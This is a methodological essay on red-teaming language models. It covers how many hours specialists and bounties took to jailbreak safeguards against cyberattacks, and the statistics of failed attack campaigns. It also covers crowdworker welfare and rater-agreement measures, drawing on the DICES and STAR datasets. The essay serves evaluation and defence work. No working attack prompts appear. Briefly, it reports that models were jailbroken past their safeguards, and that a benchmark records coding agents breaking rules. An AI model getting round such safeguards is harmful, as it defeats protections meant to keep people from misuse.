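### Specialists paid for their time

Specialists can break a model's safeguards within hours. According to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had identified, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify the final version, so the six-hour figure applies only to the earlier one.

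The June system card for Fable 5 describes in unusual detail how several groups tested the safeguards against cyberattacks by trying to get around them.

| Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks for single tasks, none universal |
| Private bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| UK AI Security Institute | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single requests, then some steps of longer attacks |
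| Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting one method, about five on another | One task involving a flaw in Firefox and several simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours on one ransomware task | No success |

The groups reached different results against nearly the same safeguards. The table shows how much a conclusion could depend on which company an evaluator hires. If Anthropic had hired only 10a Labs, it would have seen no successes from outside companies. The differences don't show that Trajectory Labs is more skilled than 10a Labs, because the two companies worked for different lengths of time and on different tasks, and Trajectory Labs had developed its successful method on an earlier version of the safeguards.

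The testers also did not all test the same system. The public bounty used Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, with safeguards similar to Fable 5's, and the outside companies mostly did the same. The private bounty and the UK institute tested Fable 5's own safeguards. The institute warned that the time it took was not comparable with its tests of other models, because its testing was still under way and it had needed to adapt its methods to long tasks. The reported times of "six hours" and "a few hours" therefore don't show which developer had the stronger safeguards.

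As a precaution, Anthropic chose tasks that its older models could usually complete. So when attackers failed to get a result from the newer system, the likely reason was the safeguards, not the model's inability to do the task.

The card gives the companies' hours but not their fees. If a specialist charged $150 an hour, twenty hours would cost $3,000, enough for 1,600 to 2,000 crowdworker attacks at the 2022 rates. Crowdworkers are probably the better buy when the harm is insulting language, because they can recognise it and will try a wider variety of approaches. But 2,000 attempts to get working ransomware may be of very little use if the people making them can't recognise it.

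Specialists also work alongside automated attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports testing by human experts and outside groups, plus more than 700,000 GPU hours used to search for universal jailbreaks.

### What a failed attack campaign shows

When attackers find nothing, the number of hours they worked puts a limit on how easy the system can be to break. Suppose that successes occur independently at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in H hours is then e^(−λH). The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

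λ = −ln(0.05) / H ≈ 3 / H.

The upper limit for 10a Labs' 20 hours of testing is 0.15 successes per hour, or about one every seven hours. The result is therefore compatible with a system that the same testers would break once every working day. The upper limit for the public bounty's roughly 1,000 hours is one universal jailbreak per 330 hours. The two jailbreaks for single tasks suggest a rate of one per 500 hours, but with so few successes the 95% interval runs from one per 140 hours to one per 4,100.

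These limits are only as accurate as the estimate of hours. Anthropic describes its figure of 1,000 hours as an order-of-magnitude estimate. *Constitutional Classifiers* made a more careful estimate for an earlier bounty with about 183 active participants. The researchers paid participants $50 to report their hours and told them the payment did not depend on the answer. They estimated a total of 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 per person. Over that interval, the limit from a search with no successes would range from one success per 1,100 hours to one per 2,500.

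The assumption of a constant rate is a bigger problem. If a jailbreak takes 20 hours of preparation, a thousand people who each try for an hour will find nothing, even though one person could break the system within a week. The results for Fable 5 suggest that continuous work matters. The UK institute needed a few hours to get answers to single requests and about two more days to extend the method to longer attacks. Trajectory Labs spent five days just adapting a method that already worked on an earlier version.

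Skill has a similar effect. If only a tenth of the 1,000 hours came from people capable of finding a universal jailbreak, only those 100 hours count, and the limit becomes one per 33 hours of skilled work.

The design of a test should therefore match the claim being tested. Anthropic wrote that it expected its safeguards to hold for several days of continuous attack by top experts. To test that, an evaluator could hire five independent expert teams and give each of them five days. If half of all such teams could succeed in that time, the chance of all five failing would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Five failures would be good evidence that fewer than half could succeed. At eight hours a day, this takes 200 hours of team time, much less than the public bounty took, and tests the claim more directly.

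Restrictions on the attackers weaken the evidence further. Participants in the Fable 5 bounties could not connect their own software directly to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and could not return to an earlier point in the conversation after the safeguards blocked them. A real attacker might be able to do both. Anthropic lists these limits, along with the short duration of the private bounty and the identity checks that kept some people out.

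Events after the launch show how much the success criterion matters. Anthropic said in a June 2026 statement that its own staff, governments and outside companies had spent thousands of hours in total testing the model without finding a universal jailbreak. Yet within three days of the launch on 9 June, the US government had learned of a narrower jailbreak, found by Amazon researchers, that led to the model's temporary withdrawal.

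Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this jailbreak was minor. Every weaker model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a software flaw. Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak on 30 June. That is consistent with the failed search for universal jailbreaks, which was never evidence that narrower ones did not exist.

In September, the Fable 5.1 card reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. The Fable 5 result used a different criterion, so the two results do not show which model was harder to break.

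### Free choice of goals or a fixed list

Ganguli and colleagues let workers choose their own topics to encourage creativity. Some of the resulting attacks surprised the researchers, including subtle attempts to obtain misinformation and a small group of conversations about animal abuse. When reviewers sorted 1,000 of the attacks using 20 topic labels, they often needed the label "Other". A fixed list of goals would probably have missed some of these attacks. But letting workers choose also left gaps, such as a lack of attacks involving code. The researchers had considered mentioning code in the instructions, and concluded that the right balance was unclear.

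The later Anthropic bounties used fixed lists of questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* gave every attacker the same ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* used eight. When everyone pursues the same goals, an evaluator can compare attackers or systems without worrying that one group chose easier targets. But a serious failure on any other subject doesn't appear in the result.

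The choice partly reflects the evaluator's training. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found in interviews that practitioners' disciplinary backgrounds influenced whether they saw red teaming as exploration or as a classification task. Two teams with the same budget and model might therefore write very different instructions without realising they had made a choice.

Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining fixed goals with free exploration, which need not reduce precision much. Suppose a team has the budget for 10,000 independent attacks and has 40 fixed goals. If it uses every attack on the fixed goals, each goal gets 250, and a success rate of 20% has a margin of error of 5.0 percentage points. If it sets aside 2,000 attacks for free exploration, each goal gets 200, and the margin grows to 5.5 points. The team should report the two parts separately, because the attackers chose the mix of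 goals in the exploratory part.

Attacks from the free part can later become fixed tests. OpenAI checked GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks that testers had found in earlier periods. *APort Vault* replays the contest's attacks against the same payment agent without its authorisation layer, the part of the system that checks whether a payment is allowed. This makes it possible to measure what the layer contributes without recruiting anyone again.

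Replaying old attacks is cheap and highly repeatable, but saved messages can't change tactics when they meet a new obstacle, as a human attacker would. If a model resists last year's attacks, the developer may have fixed those weaknesses and left others open. A low success rate on a replay is therefore weaker evidence of security than a low rate against people who are free to adapt.

### Exposure to disturbing material

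Red teaming can require people to spend hours with disturbing material. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) compares the work to content moderation, in which people review disturbing posts, and which has well-documented effects on mental health. Unlike moderators, red teamers first have to imagine the material and get the model to write it, sometimes while playing a role themselves. They then record how harmful it is and start again. The paper argues that taking part in creating the material carries risks that moderation does not.

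Ganguli and colleagues warned workers about the content, told them to choose only topics they could tolerate, and encouraged breaks. They also gave reviewers, who read other people's conversations, a group chat with the research staff and a preview of each conversation so they could skip it.

Reviewers reported little distress, averaging 0.31 for feeling upset and 0.24 for feeling afraid on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.73 for feeling attentive. The attackers said they enjoyed the work. But the reviewers' averages come from only 49 voluntary responses by 15 people. The researchers planned to send the survey after every 100 conversations, so anyone who found the work upsetting might have stopped before receiving it. The averages could also hide serious distress in one or two people.

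Experts in online safety had advised the researchers to pay for time, because quotas add to the stress. They did so for the reviewers, who earned at least $20 an hour, but most attackers remained on piece rates. Hourly pay would probably have improved the data too, since it removes the reward for submitting one template repeatedly.

The budget should include the cost of safeguards. Suppose an attacker earns $20 an hour and makes ten attacks in an hour of uninterrupted work, so each attack costs $2.00. If the attacker spends 15 minutes of every paid hour away from the task, each attack costs $2.67, which adds about $6,700 to the cost of 10,000 attacks.

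Letting people avoid topics also affects the results. Child abuse, self-harm and sexual exploitation were among the less common subjects in the 1,000 reviewed conversations. Workers may have avoided these topics or not thought of them. A small number of successes on such a topic could mean that few people tried it. A fixed list of goals makes the problem harder, since the evaluator must either assign disturbing topics to people who don't want them or accept that some goals will have fewer attackers. Recording how many people declined each topic would at least help readers see which topics few people attempted.

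Developers now protect red teamers partly through contracts. Anthropic says in its 2026 system cards that it works only with data platforms that follow its wellness standards for crowdworkers. Organisers of an open contest have less control, because participants work from home and may never speak to them. Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues (2026), in *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation*, describe a tension between doing more red teaming and protecting the people who do it. They propose libraries of ready-made scenarios as one form of support. These might spare attackers from inventing every disturbing situation themselves, but a team that relied on them too heavily would lose some of the originality it hired people for.

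## Measuring how far raters agree

To correct an attack success rate for rating errors, a team needs outputs whose correct labels it knows, and for many harms nobody has these. The team can still measure inter-rater reliability, which is how consistently different raters rate the same items. This is a weaker test than measuring accuracy, but it requires only a second rater.

### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

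The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two raters agree. It is misleading because raters also agree by chance, and they do so more often when one label is much more common than the other. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give the example of two people who each apply one label to 95% of items and another to 5%, at random. They agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of items. Artstein describes a more extreme case, in which two people search a text for phrases that make up about 1% of it. Even if they mark completely different phrases, they agree on 98% of the text.

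Cohen's kappa corrects for chance. If Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

Pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less. Kappa is for two raters who label the same items with unordered categories, such as "safe" and "unsafe".

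The table shows two invented sets of 100 transcripts, both with 95% agreement.

| | Rare harm | Common harm |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say safe | 94 | 47 |
| Both raters say unsafe | 1 | 48 |
| Only the first rater says unsafe | 3 | 3 |
| Only the second rater says unsafe | 2 | 2 |
| Percentage agreement | 95% | 95% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 93.2% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.26 | 0.90 |

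In the rare-harm set, the first rater calls 4 transcripts unsafe and the second calls 3. Chance agreement is therefore 0.04 × 0.03 + 0.96 × 0.97 = 0.9324, and kappa is 0.0176 / 0.0676 = 0.26. In the common-harm set, the raters call 51 and 50 transcripts unsafe, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90.

The low kappa for the rare-harm set reflects real disagreement about which transcripts to flag. The two raters flagged six transcripts between them, but only one of the six was flagged by both. In the other set, they flagged 53 between them, and 48 of those were flagged by both.

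But the 0.26 is based on very little data. If the second rater had flagged one more of the three transcripts the first rater flagged, kappa would have been 0.48. If the second rater had missed the one they both flagged, it would have been −0.03. The same changes in the common-harm set would move kappa only to 0.92 or 0.88. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from −0.37 to 0.89 for the rare-harm set and from 0.81 to 0.99 for the common-harm set. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, recommends always reporting such intervals.

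### Why rare harms make kappa hard to read

Kappa can fall when unsafe outputs become rarer, even if the raters are just as accurate as before. Suppose two raters each catch 90% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. If half of the outputs are unsafe, the raters agree on 86% of them all and kappa is about 0.72. If only 2% are unsafe, the raters agree on 90%, but kappa is about 0.23. Making a model much safer could therefore cause kappa to fall sharply, even with the same raters and instructions.

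*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by AI coding agents, compared automated graders with human raters. One grader's kappa was 0.85 for violations of the rules on reading files, but −0.01 and −0.02 for two other kinds of violation. Because raw agreement was high, the paper attributes the negative values largely to the rarity of those violations.

One alternative is the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which for two labels is 2Pₒ − 1. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) used it because most of its labels were "correct", and reported 0.853 alongside 92.6% agreement. But this formula only rescales the percentage agreement, so it adds no information, and PABAK is 0.90 for both sets in the table.

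Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa with a different estimate of chance agreement. For two labels, it is

Pₑ = 2p(1 − p),

where p is the average share of items that the raters call unsafe. This estimate is highest, at 0.5, when the labels are equally common, and approaches zero when one is rare. In the rare-harm set, p is 0.035 and Pₑ is 0.068, so AC1 is 0.95. In the common-harm set it is 0.90. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends AC1 or a similar measure when one outcome makes up more than 60% of cases, which would cover most red teaming of current models.

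However, raters can get a high AC1 without being able to recognise the harm. Two raters who each flag 5% of transcripts at random can expect a kappa of 0 but an AC1 of about 0.90.

The best evidence against kappa comes from an experiment with known answers. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, had more than 300 people judge the lengths of bars on a screen. They resampled the judgments into 384 sessions of 100 pairs, varying difficulty, the number of categories and how common each answer was. Because they knew the correct answers, they could estimate how much agreement came from guessing and subtract it to get the true reliability.

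When the answers were split 99 to 1, true reliability averaged 0.56. AC1 averaged 0.62 and percentage agreement 0.69, but kappa averaged only 0.04. Kappa was also too low when the answers were evenly split, at 0.37 against a true value of 0.55.

These results are a good reason not to read a low kappa as proof of careless rating. They are less useful for choosing a measure of agreement on rare harms, because the benchmark gives every item equal weight. Raters could score well by agreeing on the common answer while failing to recognise the rare one, the one safety evaluators care about. The length of the bars could also be measured, unlike the harmfulness of a phishing email. Zhao and colleagues call for further experiments to test their findings.

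*Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) notes that Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are still the dominant measures of agreement, although complaints about them have grown since 2013. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports both, along with raw agreement, because safety labels often fall mostly into one category.

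For a rare harm, the most informative addition is agreement on the "unsafe" label alone. In the rare-harm set, the two raters made seven "unsafe" judgments in total, and two of them (29%) matched the other rater's judgment. In the common-harm set, 96 of 101 matched (95%). Publishing the four counts lets readers calculate this figure and any of the coefficients.

### Three or more raters and graded scales

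Fleiss's kappa is the usual choice for three or more raters and unordered labels. It compares every pair of ratings for an item. If two raters say "unsafe" and one says "safe", one of the three pairs agrees, so agreement on that item is 1/3. The observed agreement, Pₒ, is the average over all items. The agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, is the sum of the squared shares of each label among all ratings.

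Pooling assumes that the raters are interchangeable, whereas Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from each rater's own label frequencies. Artstein and Poesio note that Fleiss's kappa generalises an older coefficient, Scott's pi, rather than Cohen's kappa. The two methods often give similar results, and both give 0.26 for the rare-harm set. Fleiss's kappa requires the same number of ratings for every item, but different people can rate different items.

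Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, so it suits crowdsourced data in which people skip items. It compares observed disagreement, Dₒ, with the disagreement expected by chance, Dₑ:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ.

The evaluator chooses how much weight to give each disagreement. For unordered labels, every disagreement counts equally, and alpha is almost identical to Fleiss's kappa when there are many items. For numerical scores, evaluators usually weight disagreements by the squared difference, so one between 0 and 4 counts 16 times as much as one between 3 and 4.

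Krippendorff's alpha can change greatly depending on how it weights disagreements. Suppose two raters score ten transcripts from 0 to 4. They both give 0 to four transcripts and 4 to two. On two others, one rater gives 0 and the other gives 1. On the last two, one gives 3 and the other gives 4. If every disagreement counts equally, alpha is 0.41. If disagreements are weighted by the squared difference between the scores, alpha is 0.94. Evaluators therefore need to report which weighting they used.

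The intraclass correlation (ICC), also used for numerical scores, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items rather than from differences between raters or random error. It assumes that neighbouring points on the scale are equally far apart.

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) has several versions. In the notation James uses, ICC(1,1) applies when each item has a different random set of raters. ICC(2,1) applies when the same raters score every item and are treated as a sample from a larger population. ICC(3,1) applies when only those particular raters matter. It measures consistency, so it ignores a constant difference between raters.

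If one rater gives four transcripts scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, ICC(3,1) is 1.00 but ICC(2,1) is 0.77. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, because a gap between them shows that some raters are systematically stricter than others. If scores of 3 or more count as successful attacks, the first rater's attack success rate is 50% and the second's is 75%. An evaluator who reported only ICC(3,1), which measures consistency, would miss this difference in strictness.

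### Agreement on Anthropic's 2022 attacks

Ganguli and colleagues used Fleiss's kappa to measure agreement when three reviewers rated 1,000 of the attacks again.

| Raters | Scale | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker and three reviewers | 0 to 4 | 0.32 |
| Attacker and three reviewers | Yes or no | 0.49 |
| Three reviewers only | Yes or no | 0.55 |

For the yes-or-no scale, the researchers counted scores of 3 and 4 as a yes. This probably explains some of the rise from 0.32 to 0.49, because Fleiss's kappa treats a 3 and a 4 as a complete disagreement on the five-point scale. An alpha with squared differences would have shown how many of the original disagreements were this minor.

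Agreement between the attackers and the reviewers can also be roughly estimated from the table. Four raters make six pairs, three of which include the attacker. If chance agreement was similar for every pair, an overall kappa of 0.49 and a kappa of 0.55 among the reviewers imply a kappa of about 0.43 between attackers and reviewers.

The question put to reviewers is a more likely cause of these low values than the rarity of successful attacks. Reviewers had to judge how successful the attacker had been at getting the assistant to "say something bad", without a definition of harm. The attackers had rated about 35% of all attacks successful. If the reviewers rated attacks successful about as often, a kappa of 0.55 means that two reviewers agreed on about 80% of transcripts.

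### The dispute over thresholds

Ganguli and colleagues described their results as "poor to fair agreement". On the most widely used scale, by the statisticians Landis and Koch, 0.32 is "fair", 0.49 and 0.55 are "moderate", values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial", and anything higher is "almost perfect". As *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, Landis and Koch acknowledged that these divisions were arbitrary. The divisions also don't apply to AC1, according to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, because values of AC1 and kappa aren't comparable.

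Many journals expect a kappa or alpha of at least 0.6. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, argue that this threshold is unreasonable for crowdsourced judgments on subjective questions. They cite values of 0.2 to 0.4 for judgments of whether online comments are toxic and 0.3 to 0.5 for users' preferences between products. A fixed threshold could lead researchers to discard such data or avoid subjective questions.

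Raters also have to be more accurate to meet a fixed threshold when the harm is rarer. The two raters who catch 90% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones easily exceed a kappa of 0.6 when half of the outputs are unsafe. When only 2% are unsafe, they would have to wrongly flag less than 1% of harmless outputs to reach 0.6.

It makes more sense to start from the error an evaluation can tolerate. *Reliability in evaluator-based tests* (Beckler, Thumser and colleagues, 2018) took this approach for a task that involved timing events in videos, simulating 4,900 evaluators with different amounts of systematic and random error to see how agreement related to error. A red team could work out how many rating errors its comparison between two models can tolerate, and then what kappa raters who make that many errors would produce at the expected harm rate.

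### Averaging several ratings

An average of several ratings is more reliable than one rating, because individual errors partly cancel out. If ρ is the reliability of a single rating, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings:

ρₖ = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The formula follows from defining reliability as the share of variation that comes from real differences between items. Averaging k ratings leaves those differences unchanged but divides the variance of independent errors by k.

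As an example, take the single-rater ICC of 0.269 from a study of three psychiatrists rating chatbot replies, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* by Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026). For three raters, the formula gives

3 × 0.269 / (1 + 2 × 0.269) = 0.525.

Eight raters would reach 0.746 and nine 0.768, so passing 0.75 would take nine raters, and reaching 0.90 would take 25. Whether 0.75 is good enough again depends on the scale. It is "excellent" on the scale that Jafari and colleagues use, but only the bottom of "good" on a rival scale restated in *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function*.

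The Spearman-Brown formula can very accurately predict the reliability of averaged ratings from that of single ratings. *k-Rater Reliability* (Wong and Paritosh, 2022) twice repeated an older study in which people rated the similarity of 353 word pairs, collecting 13 ratings per pair each time. Single ratings from the two runs agreed with an alpha of 0.574, and averages of 13 ratings agreed with an alpha of 0.940. From the single-rating alpha, the formula predicts 0.946 for the averages.

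However, the formula applies to averages, and Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for majority votes on yes-or-no questions, which many red teaming evaluations use. A team that relies on majority votes can collect a second set of ratings and measure how often the two majorities agree. Wong and Paritosh also recommend publishing the reliability of both single and combined ratings, since the average can be reliable even when the rating task is confusing.

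*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) explains that the formula also assumes new raters resemble the existing ones. The new raters must be about as reliable, and agree with the existing raters about as well as those raters agree with each other. Adding six crowdworkers to three psychiatrists would not necessarily give the reliability predicted for nine psychiatrists.

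The Spearman-Brown formula also assumes that raters' errors are independent. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, discusses a set of news summaries that three experts rated twice. Their alpha was 0.41 in the first round and 0.71 in the second, when they could see each other's first-round scores. The second figure may partly reflect careful reconsideration, but it doesn't measure how well three people agree when they work separately. Using it in the formula would exaggerate the benefit of adding independent raters.

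### Shared mistakes and other rater pools

Raters can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 transcripts contain working malware. Two raters recognise the five obvious cases but mark the other five as harmless because the code looks like an ordinary maintenance script. Their kappa is 1, but they have missed half of the successful attacks, and the published attack success rate is 5% instead of 10%. Adding more raters with the same background would not help.

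Simple instructions can lead raters to agree on wrong labels. If raters must mark every reply that begins with an apology as safe, they will agree almost perfectly, but they will all miss replies that apologise and then give the dangerous instructions. To detect shared mistakes, a team needs evidence other than agreement, such as the results of running code from the replies or a specialist's review of a sample.

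High agreement within one group of raters doesn't mean another group would agree with them. Experts and five crowdworkers rated the same news summaries. For coherence, the reliability of the average score was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers, but Narayanan found a correlation of only 0.04 between the two groups' averages.

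## Using crowdworkers to judge safety

Crowdworkers make it affordable to collect many ratings of one conversation, but they often disagree about what is safe. Some researchers treat this disagreement as error and try to reduce it with clearer rules and stricter screening of raters. Others treat it as information and want to keep every rating, because people can sincerely differ about what is harmful.

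Whether disagreement between raters means that one of them is wrong depends largely on the question they are asked. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between trained raters, who apply written guidelines, and crowd raters, who report their own perceptions. Two raters who disagree about whether a reply broke a developer's policy usually can't both be right, but they can if they were asked whether they find the reply harmful.

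Disagreement also has several causes, which leave different traces in the data.

| Source of variation | How it shows | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous items | Raters of every kind split on the same items | More context, more ratings of those items |
| Strict or lenient raters | One person says "unsafe" more often than others on the same items | Giving all raters the same items, or adjusting for each rater's baseline |
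| Background and experience | Groups differ, often only on certain topics | A balanced rater pool, or raters from the group concerned |
| Rubric wording | Raters' explanations reveal different readings of a rule | Definitions, examples and a pilot run |
| Order and fatigue | A rater's speed or strictness drifts over a session | Random order, short sessions, a few repeated items |
| Careless work | Very fast answers, or the same answer every time | Test questions, timing checks, hourly pay |

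### The DICES dataset

The most detailed public evidence on these causes comes from Google's DICES (Diversity In Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) dataset, which Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe in *DICES Dataset*. The researchers drew two samples from 8,000 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. They collected far more than the usual three to five ratings for each sampled conversation.

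| | DICES-350 | DICES-990 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 350 | 990 |
| Raters recruited | 123, all in the US | 173, in the US and India |
| Ratings per conversation | 123 | 60 to 70 |
| Conversations per rater | All 350 | Only some |
| Safety criteria | 16 | 24 |
| Raters removed for poor work | 19 | 13 |

A strict rater affects every conversation equally in DICES-350, but in DICES-990 some conversations may by chance get more strict raters than others, which makes them look more dangerous than they are.

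The 104 raters left in DICES-350 were 57 women and 47 men; 25 were White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. They checked each conversation for harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy, such as promoting a brand. They answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each criterion, and a single "yes" made that rater's overall rating "unsafe". Just over 60% of the overall ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

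Under this rule, a longer checklist produces more "unsafe" ratings. Suppose a rater has a 2% chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each criterion, independently of the others. The chance of calling a harmless conversation unsafe is 28% with 16 criteria (1 − 0.98¹⁶) and 38% with 24 (1 − 0.98²⁴). The shares of unsafe ratings in DICES-350 and DICES-990 are therefore not directly comparable.

Fatigue could also affect ratings. The median time per conversation in DICES-350 was two minutes, so a typical rater needed almost 12 hours for all 350. Aroyo and colleagues used the recorded times to find careless raters, not to measure fatigue, but the same data would show whether raters sped up or became more lenient as they went on.

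Google's trust-and-safety experts, who write guidelines for raters, also labelled the 350 conversations. One expert labelled each conversation, and a pool of five checked the label. The experts disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations. On 30%, the experts chose unsafe and the crowd chose safe, and on 4% it was the reverse. Using the crowd's majority instead of the experts' labels would therefore lower the reported rate of unsafe conversations by 26 percentage points.

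Each conversation already has 104 ratings, so hiring more crowdworkers would not close this gap. In most of the disagreements, the experts rated a conversation unsafe and the crowd rated it safe. The crowd isn't necessarily wrong, since the experts may have applied a policy that ordinary users find too strict. The majority rule may also explain part of the gap, because it counts a conversation as safe even if 45% of raters considered it unsafe.

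### Agreement within and between groups

*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) compared how much DICES-350 raters agreed with members of their own group and with everyone else. Both figures in the table are corrected for chance agreement.

| Group | Raters | Agreement within the group | Agreement with all others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latine | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 |
| Black | 23 | 0.193 | 0.181 |
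| Multiracial | 13 | 0.153 | 0.168 |
| Asian | 21 | 0.145 | 0.166 |
| White | 25 | 0.145 | 0.159 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 |

Race made a significant difference on its own, but age and gender did not. The largest differences appeared among groups defined by both race and gender. But some of these groups are tiny, and none of the differences in within-group agreement remained significant after a correction for testing many groups at once. White men agreed with one another largely because they chose "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe".

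All the figures are strikingly low. Latine raters agreed only slightly more with one another than with other raters, and White women agreed less with one another than with everyone else. A rater's demographic group is therefore a poor predictor of how that person will judge a typical conversation.

Whether crowdworkers judge a particular conversation unsafe can depend heavily on their race. In one example from the DICES dataset, a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters called this unsafe, and suggests that the history of racist violence against Black Americans explains the difference. If three raters were drawn at random and the majority decided, the conversation would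 be judged unsafe about 78% of the time with three Black raters and 30% of the time with three White raters.

### Group effects and individual differences

To separate the effect of a rater's background from personal strictness, Homan and colleagues fitted multilevel models to both parts of DICES, with 252 raters and 1,340 conversations. In simplified form, the models are

rating = overall average + rater's strictness + conversation's risk + effects of the rater's background + error.

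A statistical model with only raters and conversations explained 58.8% of the variation in ratings. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4%. The increase is small partly because the simpler model already gives each rater their own baseline, which accounts for any general effect of their background.

*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) gives a more informative figure, the share of the difference between those baselines that a rater's background can explain. In DICES-990, age, gender and ethnicity together explained 7.4% of the variance between raters, and cultural region, tested separately, explained 7.6%. The averages across eight datasets were 5.25% and 5.08%. Most differences in strictness are therefore between people whom a recruiter would put in the same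 category. However, these figures describe general strictness, so they can miss differences that appear only on certain topics, as in the lynching example.

Broad categories can also hide opposite tendencies. Homan and colleagues estimated that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call one unsafe. An evaluator who recorded both groups as "Asian" might see no effect. The estimates for Indigenous raters are less certain because the sample had only ten of them. Their predicted chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, a much steeper rise than for White raters. The paper is also inconsistent about whether older or younger raters are stricter.

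A balanced pool is still worthwhile, but one person is not enough to represent a group. If an evaluator hires one Black woman and one White man and they disagree, the disagreement may reflect their individual views rather than their race or gender.

### STAR: controlling the instructions and matching the raters

*STAR* (SocioTechnical Approach to Red teaming; Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise at Google DeepMind that tried to improve both attacking and rating. In January 2024, 225 attackers produced 8,360 conversations, and 286 people rated them. Many did both jobs, but never on the same conversation. Attacking took 1,614 hours and rating 1,622, or about 12 minutes of each per conversation, so a budget that covered only attacking would have missed half the labour.

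A program generated each attacker's instructions from up to five parameters: the rule to break, how aggressively to try, the kind of use to imitate, a topic of the attacker's choice and, for hate speech and stereotypes, the demographic group to target. Because the program set most of these values at random, the researchers could compare failure rates across combinations. They found that the model was more likely to reproduce stereotypes about women of colour than about White men, a pattern that did not appear when they looked at race and gender separately.

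The instructions also spread attacks fairly evenly across the target groups, except those from which the team couldn't recruit enough people, such as non-binary participants. The STAR conversations focused more on the intended subjects than those in two earlier datasets, including Anthropic's 2022 attacks, and were no more repetitive. But the earlier exercises used different models and had different aims, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions.

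STAR assigned conversations about a demographic group to raters from that group. To test whether this mattered, the researchers also had people outside the group rate some of the conversations.

| Rule | Outsiders who said the model broke it | Group members who said so | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 41% | 50% | < 0.01 |
| Stereotypes | 41% | 44% | 0.37 |

The evidence for this effect is convincing only for hate speech. For both rules together, the paper's text reports 45% for group members and 30% for outsiders, but its table gives 39% for outsiders, which fits the results for each rule much better. Only 17% of these conversations were rated by both group members and outsiders, so the comparison is mostly between different conversations. The instructions also told group members that they were well placed to judge harm to their group, which may have made them more alert to it.

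Raters who belonged to the targeted group objected more often to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while other raters objected more often when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive statement. Matching raters to the targeted group therefore seems to change what they notice as well as how strict they are. Among attackers, people who targeted their own group were about as successful as those who targeted another, with no significant difference.

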